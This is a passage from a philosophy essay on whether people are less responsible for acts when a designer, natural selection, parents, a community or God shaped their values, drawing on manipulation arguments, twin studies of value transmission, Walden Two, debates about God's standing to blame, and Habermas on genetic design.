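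Control is less straightforward, because selection can correct a population that strays. LibreTexts describes more than five thousand stickleback fossils from a lake bed in Nevada. After the fish entered the lake, the average number of touching bones supporting their spines quickly moved to a new value and then fluctuated around it. On one interpretation, chance kept moving the average away from that value and selection kept bringing it back.

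Yaffe's robotic tutor similarly keeps a pupil on course without any intentions, but it corrects an individual, whereas selection corrects a population. A stickleback with an unusual number of bones keeps them, though it may leave fewer young. Likewise, if Bernie turned out much gentler than his ancestors, natural selection would not make him fiercer.

The direction of selection can also change. Researchers found that selection on a species of finch on one of the Galápagos islands reversed several times over a few decades. The Illinois breeders, by contrast, selected for oilier corn for more than a century, and they reversed direction in some of their lines when they chose to.

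But a breeder has little control over any single animal. After ten generations of strict selection, fewer than one in five of Belyaev's pups belonged to the elite, and he could not have predicted what a particular fox would do on a given afternoon. So a breeder acts with intent, but with much less foresight and control than Diana has.

We can compare selective breeding with natural selection to test whether a breeder's intent matters. Suppose a goddess wants greedy people and decides who will have children for a hundred generations. In another world, repeated famines leave the same people to have the same children, because the greedy hoard food and survive. In each world, a man born after this selection steals a wallet. The two men have the same genes and upbringing, and nobody foresaw either theft.

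The goddess had some control over what the population was like, since she would have chosen different parents if she had wanted generous people. The famines would have had the same effect whatever anyone wanted. But it is hard to see why this control should excuse the first man much more than the second. If readers would excuse the first man far less readily than Ernie, then having one's temperament chosen by someone else is not enough to explain their verdict on Ernie. Diana's much tighter control over a particular act probably matters too.

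### Reasons without a reasoner

Dennett thinks that natural selection gives rise to purposes, which we usually expect only from a mind. In *The Evolution of Reasons* (2014), he distinguishes asking how something came about from asking what it is for. A lifeless world has causes but no purposes. Once organisms reproduce and selection begins, we can ask what a wing or a habit is for, and the answer can be true even though nobody designed the wing or the habit. In Rouse's account of this view, in *The Evolution of Articulated Reasons*, organisms have reasons for what they do even if they cannot represent those reasons or give them to anyone.

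Dennett had earlier discussed birds that nest on the ground. When a predator approaches, the parent flutters away as if injured, and the predator follows it instead of finding the chicks. Protecting the chicks is a good reason to flutter, but the bird need not understand it. Dennett says that if neither the bird nor its ancestors recognised the reason, Mother Nature did, "That is to say: nobody."

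One objection is that calling this a reason adds nothing to the causal explanation. Birds that fluttered lost fewer chicks, and their descendants inherited the habit. Dennett can reply that calling it a reason identifies the effect that explains why the habit spread. Fluttering also uses energy and stirs up dust, but those effects don't explain why the bird does it.

Dennett goes further when he treats explanations by natural selection as continuous with explanations by beliefs and desires. If he is right, Diana and natural selection may differ only in degree. von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs add nothing to the explanation. Diana's beliefs do help explain what she makes, because she uses them to compare possible zygotes before making one. Dennett's own definition of control also requires a controller with wishes,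 so even if selection gives Bernie's temperament a purpose, it doesn't follow that anything controls Bernie.

### Selected for what?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that natural selection can't distinguish between traits that always occur together. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. If every animal with one trait has the other, the animals that survive will have both. A breeder could want the pumping and not care about the sound, and we could ask her which she wanted. Fodor argued that without a mind, nothing makes it true that selection was for one trait rather than the other.

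*Jerry Fodor tells Julian Baggini why he thinks Darwin got it wrong* recounts the hostile response to a 2007 article in which Fodor tried out these ideas. Dennett was among those who wrote in to object. Another reader wrote to the London Review of Books that Fodor seemed to be attacking an extreme view that hardly anyone holds, that every trait is an adaptation.

Prospect's *What Darwin Got Wrong by Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini*, a review of the book that followed, gives a more direct answer. When two traits are tightly linked, selection must take both or neither, but one may help the animal survive while the other does not. We can tell which one helps by imagining each without the other. An animal whose heart pumped silently would live, but one whose heart thumped without pumping would die. Pumping therefore explains why hearts spread, even if no animal ever had a silent heart.

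This seems right, and it means that selection for a trait requires neither a mind nor an intention. If we say that selection favoured anger because it deterred rivals, we mean that deterring rivals is how anger helped our ancestors reproduce. This doesn't imply that anyone meant Bernie to be angry, so Waller's principle still gives him no excuse. Even if Fodor were right after all, and a designer could give a trait a purpose that selection couldn't, we would still need an argument that this purpose makes the person less to blame.

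### Whether the values are correct

Whether someone's values are correct is a separate question from whether he is responsible for acting on them. A designer who knew moral truths could give a person moral beliefs because they were true. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) argues that natural selection did not do this. Street presents a dilemma for realists, who hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. If evolution shaped our values without any relation to such truths, she says, relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. If realists say instead that selection led our ancestors towards the truth, they have to defend a link that Street finds scientifically implausible. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) replies that the three main objections to such a link fail.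 *Darwin and moral realism* (Skarsaune 2011) argues that realists can accept one side of the dilemma if a particular normative claim is true and the other if it is false. Even if Street is right about evolution, a designer may not aim at the truth either. The fox breeders of Prince Edward Island bred for coats that would sell, and by 1913 a breeding pair cost 30,000 Canadian dollars. Someone who designed people for profit might deliberately give them false moral beliefs if those were more profitable.

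## Upbringing and culture: people who intend but control little

Parents and teachers fall between Diana and natural selection. Like Diana, they want a particular person to turn out a certain way. In *Personal and Family Sources of Parents' Socialization Values*, Barni, Ranieri and colleagues (2017) studied 325 Italian families with a teenage child and distinguished the values parents want their children to adopt from the values they hold themselves. But we don't usually excuse an adult merely because his parents tried to shape him. If a man cheats his business partner, we still blame him even if his father wanted him to be competitive.

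Someone who excuses Ernie because of Diana's intention therefore has to explain why a father's intention doesn't excuse his child. The obvious explanation is that Diana controls the result and fathers mostly don't. To test this, we need cases where adults have far more control than usual, and some measure of how much control ordinary parents have.

### A community that trains a murderer

In the third of Pereboom's four cases, a community that values self-interest trains the young Professor Plum, and as a result he often, but not always, reasons selfishly. As an adult he can recognise moral reasons and sometimes acts on them, but when he stands to gain from Ms. White's death, his training leads inevitably to his decision to kill her.

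Pereboom's third case connects his science-fiction cases to ordinary life. The programmers in the second case and the community in the third both want Plum to be selfish, but the community uses only familiar methods such as praise and punishment. Pereboom asks why training wouldn't excuse Plum if programming with the same result does.

Fischer would reject the argument at an earlier case in the series. Pereboom reports in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that Fischer excuses the Plum whom neuroscientists control directly but not the Plum they programmed at the start. His reason is that a responsible person's decision must come from a process that is her own. In the theory he developed with Ravizza, people come to own this process partly through their upbringing. Adults praise and blame a child, and she learns to see herself as someone whose choices have effects and who can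 fairly be praised or blamed for them. On this view, training by other people helps to make us responsible. A sceptic could answer that a community might teach a boy to see himself as a fair target for blame just as deliberately as it taught him to be selfish.

Our verdict on the third Plum probably depends on how we imagine his childhood. If his parents beat him whenever he shared a toy, we may excuse him because they damaged him. If they only admired ambition, we may blame him, since many people have parents like that. But the case requires training that guarantees a murder thirty years later, and admiring ambition doesn't guarantee one.

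### Wanting what the planners chose

The psychologist B. F. Skinner, who studied how rewards and punishments change behaviour, imagined a very effective upbringing in his 1948 novel *Walden Two*. A small community raises its children together, using methods that experts have planned and tested. One of its founders, Frazier, shows it to visitors, including a sceptical philosopher named Castle. To teach self-control, the carers give young children lollipops dipped in powdered sugar, so that even a single lick will show. The children may eat the lollipops later in the day if they haven't licked them before then. When Castle asks whether the children who miss a picnic feel jealous, their carer, Mrs. Nash, doesn't understand the question.

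The adults of Walden Two do as they please. Nobody threatens them, and their upbringing taught them to want only what the community can give them. Robert Kane, an incompatibilist, calls this covert non-constraining control. A robber with a gun constrains his victim by making her act against her will. Non-constraining controllers instead shape what a person wants, so that she gladly does what they have chosen. Their control is covert if she doesn't know about it. Kane thinks that people raised this way lack free will even though they can do what they want.

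Jean-Jacques Rousseau had recommended something similar in *Emile*, his eighteenth-century book on education. Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, quotes his advice that a teacher should let a child believe he is in control while secretly arranging everything around him. "There is no subjugation so perfect as that which keeps the appearance of freedom," Rousseau writes. The child should do only what he wants, but he should want only what the teacher wants and never take a step that the teacher hasn't foreseen. Rousseau's teacher has intent, foresight and control, as Diana does, but he has to work for years to maintain that control.

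Skinner says Rousseau could give this advice because he had unlimited faith in teachers' benevolence. Skinner had less. People tend to resist control that hurts them, by running away from a master or overthrowing a government, but they are much less likely to resist rewards, even ones that lead to harm later. Skinner thinks the real threat is a system of slavery so well designed that nobody revolts. But he is worried about exploitation, and how well a planner treats people is a separate question from whether those people deserve blame for what they do.

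Skinner doesn't think the solution is to stop controlling people, because refusing to control someone only leaves the control to "other parts of the social and non-social environments" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, *Beyond Freedom and Dignity. Chapter 5*, 2021). *Walden Two* defends its planners in the same way. According to SparkNotes' *Plot Analysis*, the science of behaviour transfers control from forces such as propaganda, advertising and random chance to people who know how to change behaviour for the better.

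Skinner is right that removing the planners wouldn't let children choose their own first values. But an unplanned environment doesn't control a child in Dennett's sense, because it has no wishes about how she turns out. Advertisers and playmates do have wishes, but these often differ. If a child in Walden Two became quarrelsome, the planners could revise their methods until she calmed down. In an ordinary town, nobody could adjust all the influences on her to produce the same result. Yaffe's captor differs from simple misfortune in a similar way, though both shape a child.

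A 1972 reply to Skinner in Partisan Review argued that free acts would still differ from coerced ones even if genes and environment explained both. This doesn't answer Kane, since nobody coerces the people of Walden Two. The reply also described another kind of freedom, which comes from knowing what influences us, as people sometimes learn in psychoanalysis. The people of Walden Two may lack this freedom. When Mrs. Nash says she doesn't understand Castle's question about envy, Frazier smiles and says he hopes she won't try. People can't easily assess their upbringing if they can't think about the feelings it was meant to remove.

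### Education and indoctrination

Few people object to teaching children values, but many object to indoctrinating them. Merry's *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs* begins with John Dewey's description of reflective thought as careful consideration of a belief in light of the grounds for it and the conclusions it leads to. This suggests that education should leave a person able to think about her beliefs this way, whereas indoctrination makes her less able to.

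Suppose Hannah grows up in a strict but loving home. Her parents are devout and forbid her to lie. They expect her to obey at once but let her ask for reasons afterwards. She attends a religious school, and most of her friends belong to the same church. At thirty, she refuses to falsify her employer's accounts. She also refuses to speak to her brother, who has left the church.

Hannah's parents taught her not to lie before she could follow an argument about lying. Nearly all parents do this, so a good education can't require reasons for every value from the start, but it can require that the child be able to examine the value later. When Hannah was nine, she asked whether she could lie to spare her grandmother's feelings, and her parents discussed it with her. But they also taught her that doubting the church was a sin, so guilt stopped her whenever she began to question it. They educated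 her about honesty but indoctrinated her about the church. We might therefore give her full credit for refusing to falsify the accounts but blame her somewhat less for shunning her brother.

Another possible difference is whether the child can answer back. Diana shapes Ernie before he exists, but parents raise a child who can argue with them. *Parent–Child Value Similarity* recommends treating the resemblance between parents and children as the result of mutual influence, instead of assuming that parents pass their values down. Hannah talked her parents into a later bedtime, and they became less strict with her younger brother. Strictness can make it easier for a child to answer back, because a rule she knows about gives her something to argue against. Rousseau's pupil never sees a rule, so he has less opportunity to resist than Hannah.

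Competing influences may also protect a child. Hannah has a public library and an aunt who belongs to no church, and either might suggest ways to live that her parents never mentioned. This matters on Barnes's view that freedom requires being able to act on ideas one's community has not supplied. If her parents had kept her away from both, we might consider her less responsible for shunning her brother. Yet a girl in a remote valley might hear just as few other opinions because no outsiders visit. If a narrow upbringing would partly excuse Hannah, it would partly excuse this girl too, although nobody set out to isolate her.

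Haji and Cuypers (2008) try to explain how a child's values can be authentic, meaning truly her own, when other people gave them to her. If a value is authentic only when a person accepts it in light of values she already holds, a young child's first values can't be authentic, because she has nothing to judge them by. Haji and Cuypers avoid this problem by relating authenticity to the child's future responsibility as an adult. Her first values are authentic in this sense if her upbringing gives her what she needs to become a responsible person and doesn't instil anything, or use any method, that would prevent it.

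By this standard, Hannah's honesty is authentic even though her parents instilled it. Her guilt about doubting the church is a problem only if it stops her from ever questioning what she was taught. What her parents intended makes no difference, and the same standard applies to the girl in the valley. But we can't apply the standard without knowing what prevents responsibility, and an incompatibilist will say that determinism does. The standard also doesn't help a compatibilist who wants to excuse Ernie, because he meets it: Diana gave him excellent powers of judgement. The third Plum seems to meet it too, since Pereboom says that Plum can still recognise moral reasons and regulate his conduct by them.

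### Measuring the influence of parents

Psychologists have compared parents' values with their children's by asking both how closely they resemble imaginary people, such as someone who likes to be in charge or who wants to help others. Kandler, Gottschling and Spinath (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Parent–Child Transmission of Value Orientations*, collected such ratings from 399 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11, and from 388 of their mothers and 249 of their fathers.

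Parents' and children's ratings were only weakly related. The correlations for the eight values ranged from −0.02 to 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The highest was between fathers and sons on self-direction, the importance of making one's own choices. Even there, differences between fathers could account for only about 5% of the differences between sons.

Some of this resemblance comes from genes. Identical twins share all their genes, while other twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins have more similar values, genes probably contribute. By adding the parents' ratings, Kandler and colleagues could also estimate whether parents influence their children in other ways. In their model, the expected correlation between mother and child is:

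r = ½a²(1 + μ) + m + μf

Here a² is the share of the differences between people that comes from genes whose effects add up, μ is the correlation between the two parents, and m and f are the mother's and father's non-genetic influences. μ matters because people often marry someone like themselves.

For the scale from conservation to openness to change, the estimates were a² = 0.41 and μ = 0.22. If parents influenced their children only through genes, the expected correlation would be ½ × 0.41 × 1.22 = 0.25. The actual correlations, corrected for age and sex, were between 0.10 and 0.18. Parents and children were less alike than genes alone would predict, so there was no extra resemblance for the parents' example or teaching to explain.

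Averaged over the eight values, genes accounted for 26% of the differences between children, and non-genetic transmission from parents accounted for 1%. Influences that the twins shared but did not get from their parents accounted for 7%. Influences the twins did not share, together with measurement error, accounted for 65%.

Knafo and Spinath, in *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, and Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015), in *Values in Middle Childhood*, also found that growing up in the same home had fairly small effects on young twins' values. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of values, including those of adults.

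| Study | Sample | Differences due to genes | Differences due to the environment twins share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandler and colleagues | 399 German pairs aged 7–11, with parents | 26% on average | 8% on average, including 1% from parents |
| Knafo and Spinath | 271 German pairs aged 7–11 | 28–55% | None found |
| Uzefovsky and colleagues | 174 Israeli pairs aged 7 | 29–47% for three groups of values, none for openness to change | 19% for openness to change, none for the others |
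| *Beyond culture and the family* | All published twin studies | 24.5–85.7% where the effect was significant | Generally weaker than genes |

Religion and some political attitudes follow a different pattern. Uzefovsky and colleagues cite research in which twins' shared environment accounted for 44% of the differences in religious values during adolescence and 37% in young adulthood. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) studied 1,440 German twin families, with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. Apart from passing on genes, parents influenced their children's authoritarianism, which includes a preference for established conventions, but had no significant influence on how far their children thought some groups should rank above others. So Hannah's parents may have had more effect on her attitude to the church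 than on how much she cares about success.

### Influence and control

Parents could have a substantial effect on their children's values despite the figure of 1%, because twin studies explain only why people *differ*. If every parent in a country successfully taught kindness, all the children would be kinder, but this teaching would explain none of the differences between them. Kandler and colleagues mention this possibility in the 2016 study, where parents and children both rated benevolence highly and power lowest. A whole culture can shape people's values in this way, often without anyone planning it.

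The 65% may also include some of the parents' influence. Two sisters can react to the same strict father in opposite ways, one becoming obedient and the other rebellious. He has affected both, but twin studies count his effect as an influence they don't share. If he wanted the rebellious sister to be obedient, though, he hasn't controlled her.

The genetic estimates are uncertain too, partly because parents respond to what a child is already like. If a boy's genes make him adventurous and his parents therefore take him climbing, a study may count the effect of the climbing as genetic. The Infinitesimal's *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* adds that cultural transmission can look just like genetic transmission, and that separating them may require data on adopted or fostered children. In any case, parents don't control their children's values merely by passing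 on genes they did not choose.

Even a perfect measure of resemblance would not tell us how much parents control. A timid father may want a bold daughter. If she becomes bold, he has got what he wanted, even though their values are less alike. To know whether he controlled this, we would need to know whether she would have become cautious if he had wanted that instead. Barni and colleagues distinguish the values parents hold from those they want their children to adopt, but twin studies of personal values don't usually measure what parents want.

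These studies also compare families as they are, few if any of which resemble Walden Two, so they can't show how much control an upbringing could give someone. Ordinary parents lack the planners' knowledge and can't keep other people from influencing their children. They may want a kind daughter as much as Diana wants Ernie to do A, but if they had wanted a ruthless one, their efforts might have made little difference.

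Pereboom's third case is less ordinary than it looks. Plum's community uses the same methods as many real families, but its training guarantees that he will commit a murder decades later, and nothing in the twin studies suggests that typical parents have such power. A compatibilist who thinks control matters can therefore excuse this Plum and still blame people who had a normal upbringing. The incompatibilist will reply that a child doesn't control what her parents leave undetermined either, because her genes, her friends and countless accidents help determine it.

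## God as designer, and who may blame the creature

Unlike Diana, parents can't guarantee what their child will do. Many religious believers think God can. Such believers faced the question about designers long before philosophers invented Ernie, because they also believed that God punishes people for their sins.

### Everything according to a plan

Theological determinism is the view that God determines everything that happens. The Westminster Confession of Faith, a seventeenth-century Protestant creed, comes close to stating it. It describes God's power to "uphold, direct, dispose, and govern all creatures, actions, and things", in accordance with his infallible foreknowledge and unchanging will. Cyr, in *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists*, finds this wording too imprecise for his purposes and defines theological determinism roughly as the view that, given God's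 decrees, only one future is possible.

God could carry out such decrees by creating a deterministic universe and leaving it to run, much as Diana leaves Ernie to grow up. But many believers think God is more closely involved. In *Human Freewill and Divine Predestination*, Antony Flew quotes Thomas Aquinas's claim that we receive from God "not only the power of willing but its employment also."

In *Manipulation Arguments and the Freedom to do Otherwise*, Todd distinguishes a God who simply sees the future from one who knows it only by determining it. Todd imagines that Diana wants Ernie to lie but also wants him to be free to tell the truth. Ernie is torn, yet Diana stays calm while he decides. Todd thinks she would be nervous if she had really left the choice to him. A God who could simply see the future would also have no need to worry, but Todd would not doubt Ernie's freedom on that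 account. If God knows the future only by determining it, however, Todd thinks God is in the same position as Diana. Her calm is only a sign that Ernie is unfree, since he would be no freer if she forgot what she had arranged and started to worry.

Some theological determinists have held that people still sin freely. Martin Luther told Erasmus that a sinner sins necessarily but willingly, unlike a thief dragged off to be punished.

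### Flew's hypnotist

In 1955, Flew compared people whose choices God controls to people under hypnosis (described in Gundogdu 2015, *On Flew's Compatibilism and His Objections to Theistic Libertarianism*). But he was a compatibilist about natural causes. In one of his examples, Murdo asks Mairi to marry him, and neither is under any pressure. Flew thought Murdo acted of his own free will, even though he might not have thought of marriage if his glands had been in a different state, and his friends may have seen the proposal coming.

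Flew judged God's influence differently. He argued that if God is the ultimate and sufficient cause of everything we do, it is as absurd to hold us responsible before God as to hold a puppet responsible for its movements. Because puppets can't suffer, he turned to hypnosis as a closer comparison, but he thought even this was too mild. When one person hypnotises another, someone is still awake who can tell the difference, and the subject may have agreed to it beforehand. If God controls everyone, no one is outside that control to recognise it, and no one agreed to it.

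We may excuse a hypnotist's subject because the hypnotist's suggestions may bypass the subject's judgement. That reason doesn't apply to God's creatures, since a God who designs people from the beginning need not bypass anything, and this weakens the comparison between God and a hypnotist.

Flew's argument suggests that people can be responsible for acts determined by nature but not for acts determined by God. In Cyr's terms, this view combines natural compatibilism with theological incompatibilism. Flew probably didn't hold it consistently. In the same 1955 essay, he argued that God could have arranged the laws of nature so that everyone always freely chose to do right, which implies that an act can be free even if God fixed it. In the 1980s and 1990s, he distinguished physical causes, which make their effects inevitable, from motives, which only incline us to act. If Murdo is free because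 his motives only incline him, then what matters is whether a person is compelled or only inclined, and a blind cause could compel someone too.

By 2003, Flew was saying that he and other compatibilists of the 1950s had thought an act could be free even if it was necessitated, "whether by God or Nature". He now objected that it is unjust for a creator to punish his creatures forever for offences he made them freely choose. This objection concerns what God may do to sinners and doesn't require them to be innocent.

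### Why a compatibilist might treat God differently

The mixed view would help a compatibilist who believes in God explain why there is evil. According to the free will defence, God permits wrongdoing because free choice is valuable and even God can't guarantee that free creatures will always choose well. Bishop (1993), in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defence*, explains that compatibilism seems to rule out this defence, because if determined people can be free, God need only choose laws and a starting state that lead everyone to do right freely.

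In a proposal that Cyr discusses, Jason Turner tries to save the defence by adding a condition on freedom. A person does not act freely if someone else arranged things knowing that this would causally determine the act, and did so in order to bring it about. Under this condition, God can't deliberately determine our good deeds and leave them free, although deeds determined by blind causes can still be free.

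Turner's condition applies only to acts the designer is trying to bring about. If God arranged the universe to make people kind, foreseeing some thefts as a side effect, the kind acts would be unfree and the thefts might be free. People could then deserve blame for the thefts God regretted but no praise for the kindness he wanted. Turner could extend the condition to everything God knowingly determines, but it would then no longer depend on God's purpose.

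### A child's first responsible choice

Gary Watson had already argued that compatibilists must accept responsible agents with designers. Take any conditions that a compatibilist considers sufficient for responsibility. People could meet them in a deterministic world, and a powerful enough being could create that world on purpose. This works against conditions that don't mention where the agent came from, but Turner's condition does mention it. Cyr therefore has to show that adding such a condition is a mistake. He does so by comparing two versions of Professor Plum as a child:

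1. Little Plum, who has no designer, wants to snatch his sister's toy. He realises that this would upset her, wants to please their father, and leaves the toy alone. Suppose this is the first act for which he is responsible.
2. He is acting on a character he did not choose or control. A compatibilist who believes that people are ever responsible must accept that he can be responsible anyway.
3. Neuroscientists programmed a second little Plum at the start of his life to be exactly like the first. He also leaves the toy alone, for the same reasons and with the same control over what he does. So he is equally responsible.
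4. The two boys have equal control over everything they do afterwards. If the first Plum is responsible for murdering Ms. White as an adult, so is the second.
5. A person whom God has determined has no less control than the programmed Plum. So anyone who thinks that people can be responsible when nature determines what they do should say the same when God does.

The second step is hard to reject. Bishop points out that if freedom required us to determine our own starting point, only a self-created being could be free. He thinks an outsider could set someone's initial state of mind without taking away that person's freedom, though this might keep that freedom from contributing to other important goods.

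Katherin Rogers, an incompatibilist, describes a series of universes in which God makes you commit a murder, with less direct involvement each time. In the last, God arranges everything at the beginning and then disappears. Rogers sees no relevant difference between this universe and a deterministic one that God never made, and concludes that nobody is responsible in either. Cyr agrees that there is no relevant difference, but thinks people can be responsible in both.

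Cyr's conclusion is also limited, because he concentrates on design at the beginning of life and sets aside the version of Plum's story in which neuroscientists intervene from moment to moment. His argument is enough to show that people could be responsible under *some* form of theological determinism. But if God produces each decision directly, as Aquinas's words suggest, a compatibilist might excuse us as Fischer excuses the directly controlled Plum, because the process leading to the decision isn't our own.

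### Can origin matter if control doesn't change?

The third step assumes that equal control means equal responsibility. Someone who holds the mixed view can deny this by taking what De Marco and Cyr call a manipulator-focused view. The programmed boy may control his hand as well as the other boy does and still be subject to someone else's will.

Turner compares acting freely to being a genuine banknote or a real Rembrandt. A perfect forgery may be indistinguishable from the original, but it has the wrong history. The comparison shows that indistinguishable things can differ in an important property because of their origins, but not that responsibility is such a property. A banknote's history matters because only certain institutions may issue money. We would need a comparable reason to think that people are less responsible for their acts when a designer intended them.

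Cyr considers a condition of this sort and calls it ad hoc unless someone gives a deeper explanation for it. He suspects that we are really responding to the programmed boy's lack of choice over his character, which the other boy shares. He also cites Carolina Sartorio's suggestion that a manipulator's presence makes the manipulated person seem less responsible, much as a soldier in a firing squad may *feel* less responsible because others are shooting too. Phillips and Shaw's experiments count against the simplest version of this explanation, that people merely transfer blame to the manipulator.

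Cyr leaves open the further reply that the cases involve different kinds of control. Deery and Nahmias's account could explain the difference, since it treats Diana as the source of Ernie's act but Bernie as the source of his own. That explanation probably makes this the best way to resist Cyr's third step. But the account depends on a comparison of causal strength that gives the wrong result in the case of the mob boss and his assassin, and its defenders would have to explain why a rival cause makes someone less responsible when his own abilities are unchanged.

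### Standing to blame

Blame can be inappropriate even when the person receiving it deserves it. King (2015), in *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame*, recalls a television advertisement in which a father finds drugs in his son's room and demands to know where he learned to use them. The boy shouts that he learned it from watching his father. The boy may well deserve blame, but his father is in a poor position to blame him.

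Philosophers say that the father lacks *standing* to blame his son. The term comes from law, where typically only someone harmed by a wrong can sue over it. A person without legal standing can't sue, but the father does blame his son. King therefore takes moral standing to be what a person needs to blame someone legitimately.

Todd (2012), in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, uses this idea in a new argument for incompatibilism. Earlier manipulation arguments asked whether *we* may blame Ernie. Todd asks whether the person who set up his wrongdoing may blame him, and it seems very strange to suppose that she may. King sets out the argument for a God who writes the script for everything we do:

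1. If theological determinism is true, God can't blame us for our wrong acts, even if we meet every compatibilist condition for responsibility.
2. The best explanation is that incompatibilism is true, which means that we aren't responsible for those acts.
3. So incompatibilism is true.

The obvious alternative is that God has lost his standing to blame us, like the father in the advertisement. Todd replies that being involved in someone's wrongdoing removes standing only if the involvement was wrong or reduced the other person's freedom. He supposes that God did nothing wrong, because the script produces the best possible world. And a compatibilist can't say that the script took away our freedom.

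Todd supports this with two stories, which Cyr quotes, each about a commander of a Nazi death camp. In the first, Steffen orders a guard, Thomas, to sound the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Thomas does so, and the prisoners die. Steffen can't blame him. In the second, Jonas gives Thomas the same order, but Jonas secretly opposes the regime and is trying to save prisoners without losing his position. He chose Thomas as the man most likely to take pity on them and keep quiet. Jonas can blame Thomas for sounding the alarm, even though Jonas ordered him to do it.

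The pair shows that mere involvement doesn't remove standing to blame. But Jonas hoped Thomas would disobey, whereas Diana wants Ernie to do wrong and makes sure he will. McKenna, in *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument*, says this intention best explains why a manipulator can't blame the person she manipulated.

### Deserving blame that the designer may not give

King objects that Todd's explanation would apply to anyone who blames Ernie. If Ernie isn't responsible, nobody can fairly blame him, yet blame from God seems *especially* wrong. This objection will persuade people who think Ernie's victim could fairly blame him. An incompatibilist will deny that anyone could, and may say that the unfairness is just easier to notice in God's case.

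A better test is to look for cases where someone loses the standing to blame a person who is clearly responsible. Matheson argues in *Manipulators and Moral Standing* (2019) that manipulating someone into an act removes the manipulator's standing to blame him for it, and he supports this with examples of everyday manipulation and cases in which determinism is false. A man who spends months coaxing a friend into an affair can't then reproach the friend for being unfaithful, but the friend's wife can, whether or not determinism is true.

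Todd could answer that the man lost his standing by doing something wrong. King therefore describes a case in which the blamer's involvement is permissible. Charlie knows that Linus is trying to lose weight and has promised his family to avoid sweets. He takes Linus to a restaurant next door to a wonderful ice cream shop, reasonably believing that Linus will resist, but Linus gives in. Linus's family may blame him for breaking his promise. But if Charlie scolds him, Linus can reply that Charlie brought him there knowing how hard it would be to resist.

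Charlie neither acted wrongly nor took away Linus's freedom, so Todd's two conditions seem to leave something out. The example is weaker than it could be, because Charlie was a little unkind, and some readers may feel that this is why he should keep quiet. In King's other example, Franklin lends Lucy a rifle and she shoots someone with it. Franklin can still blame her if she lied about why she wanted it. But King thinks he can't if he had every reason to expect the shooting, even if he was somehow permitted to lend the rifle.

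Charlie and Franklin did not intend anyone to do wrong, so King's examples suggest that knowingly contributing to a wrong can be enough to remove someone's standing to blame. On McKenna's explanation, a goddess who foresaw Ernie's theft but did not want it might still be able to blame him. King would probably say that she is too deeply involved in the theft to do so.

King also argues that Todd's best possible world undermines God's standing to blame Ernie. If God could have made an equally good world without Ernie's crime, God was wrong to plan it and, by Todd's own rule, has no standing to blame Ernie. If the crime was necessary, God has reason to want Ernie to do exactly what he does. King compares God to Seth, who follows Cain as Cain sets out to murder Abel. Cain shoots the wrong man, a terrorist about to set off a bomb that would kill millions. Others might blame Cain for his murderous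 intentions, but Seth is poorly placed to do so, because he knew what the shot would prevent and would not have wanted Cain to hold his fire.

King is tempted to say that if God's plan is justified, Ernie's crime is justified too, which would mean that Ernie deserves no blame at all. The reply to Todd doesn't need so strong a claim, because the comparison with Seth is enough. The claim is also implausible, since Ernie knew nothing of the plan and acted for selfish reasons.

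Cyr mentions that compatibilists could instead reject Todd's first premise and accept that God can blame the people he has determined. Cyr thinks this option is viable but doesn't work out the details. It is less attractive because it requires us to give up the reaction that made Todd's question interesting, while King and McKenna can explain it.

If they are right, Diana's part in Ernie's life changes who can complain about what he does. Suppose he steals a wallet, as she planned. If Diana reproached him, he could answer that she created him to steal it. He couldn't say this to the wallet's owner, who had no part in the plan. When Bernie steals a wallet, no designer planned the theft, and King points out that the laws of nature can't blame anyone, so they have no standing to lose. Having a designer rather than only blind causes behind one's acts therefore affects who may blame the thief,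 but both men could still deserve the same blame.

We may be reluctant to blame Ernie partly because, when we picture Diana watching him commit the theft she arranged, we notice that *she* can't condemn him and conclude too quickly that nobody can. Similarly, a father who taught his son to cheat can hardly reproach him for cheating a business partner, though the partner still can. None of the experiments on manipulation described earlier asked people who was entitled to blame, so this explanation of our reluctance is only a possibility. Even if it is right, it doesn't prove that Ernie deserves blame, since an incompatibilist may have other reasons for excusing him.

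## Living by values another person chose

If Ernie learned that Diana had made him, he might care less about whether he deserved blame than about whether his life was his own and whether he could deal with her as an equal. Someone can be fully responsible for what she does and still object that another person chose what she would be like. Philosophers have mostly discussed this objection when considering parents who might one day choose their children's genes and governments that might use drugs to improve people's behaviour.

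### A plan the child can't answer

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that parents should not choose their children's genes to suit their own preferences. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because we can reasonably assume that the future person would consent to that.

Suppose a clinic alters the embryo that becomes Iris because her parents want a musician. She finds out at fifteen. She plays the violin well, but she would rather study insects. Her friend Tessa's parents also wanted a musician, but they relied on lessons, praise and nagging.

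Habermas thinks Tessa can answer her parents in a way that Iris can't. Tessa's parents had to influence her through language, and so through reasons. She may have been too young to follow these reasons at first, but she can examine them later, decide they were bad and free herself from the expectations that went with them. Iris can quarrel with her parents about their decision, but she can't change the result by arguing. Habermas calls a genetic programme a "mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

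He thinks this could harm Iris in two ways:

1. She may stop seeing herself as the sole author of her life. Habermas suggests that to think of her acts as her own, a person must be able to trace herself back to a beginning that nobody else controlled. Following Hannah Arendt, he takes an ordinary birth to be a beginning of this kind.
2. She may stop seeing herself as her parents' equal. All children depend on their parents, but they usually grow out of it. Iris can never change places with the people who designed her, because she can't draw up a design for them.

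Habermas fears that Iris's understanding of herself could be harmed. He does not claim that she has fewer rights than Tessa, or that other people will look down on her. He is unsure how likely the harm is, and asks why people shouldn't get used to such knowledge and shrug it off.

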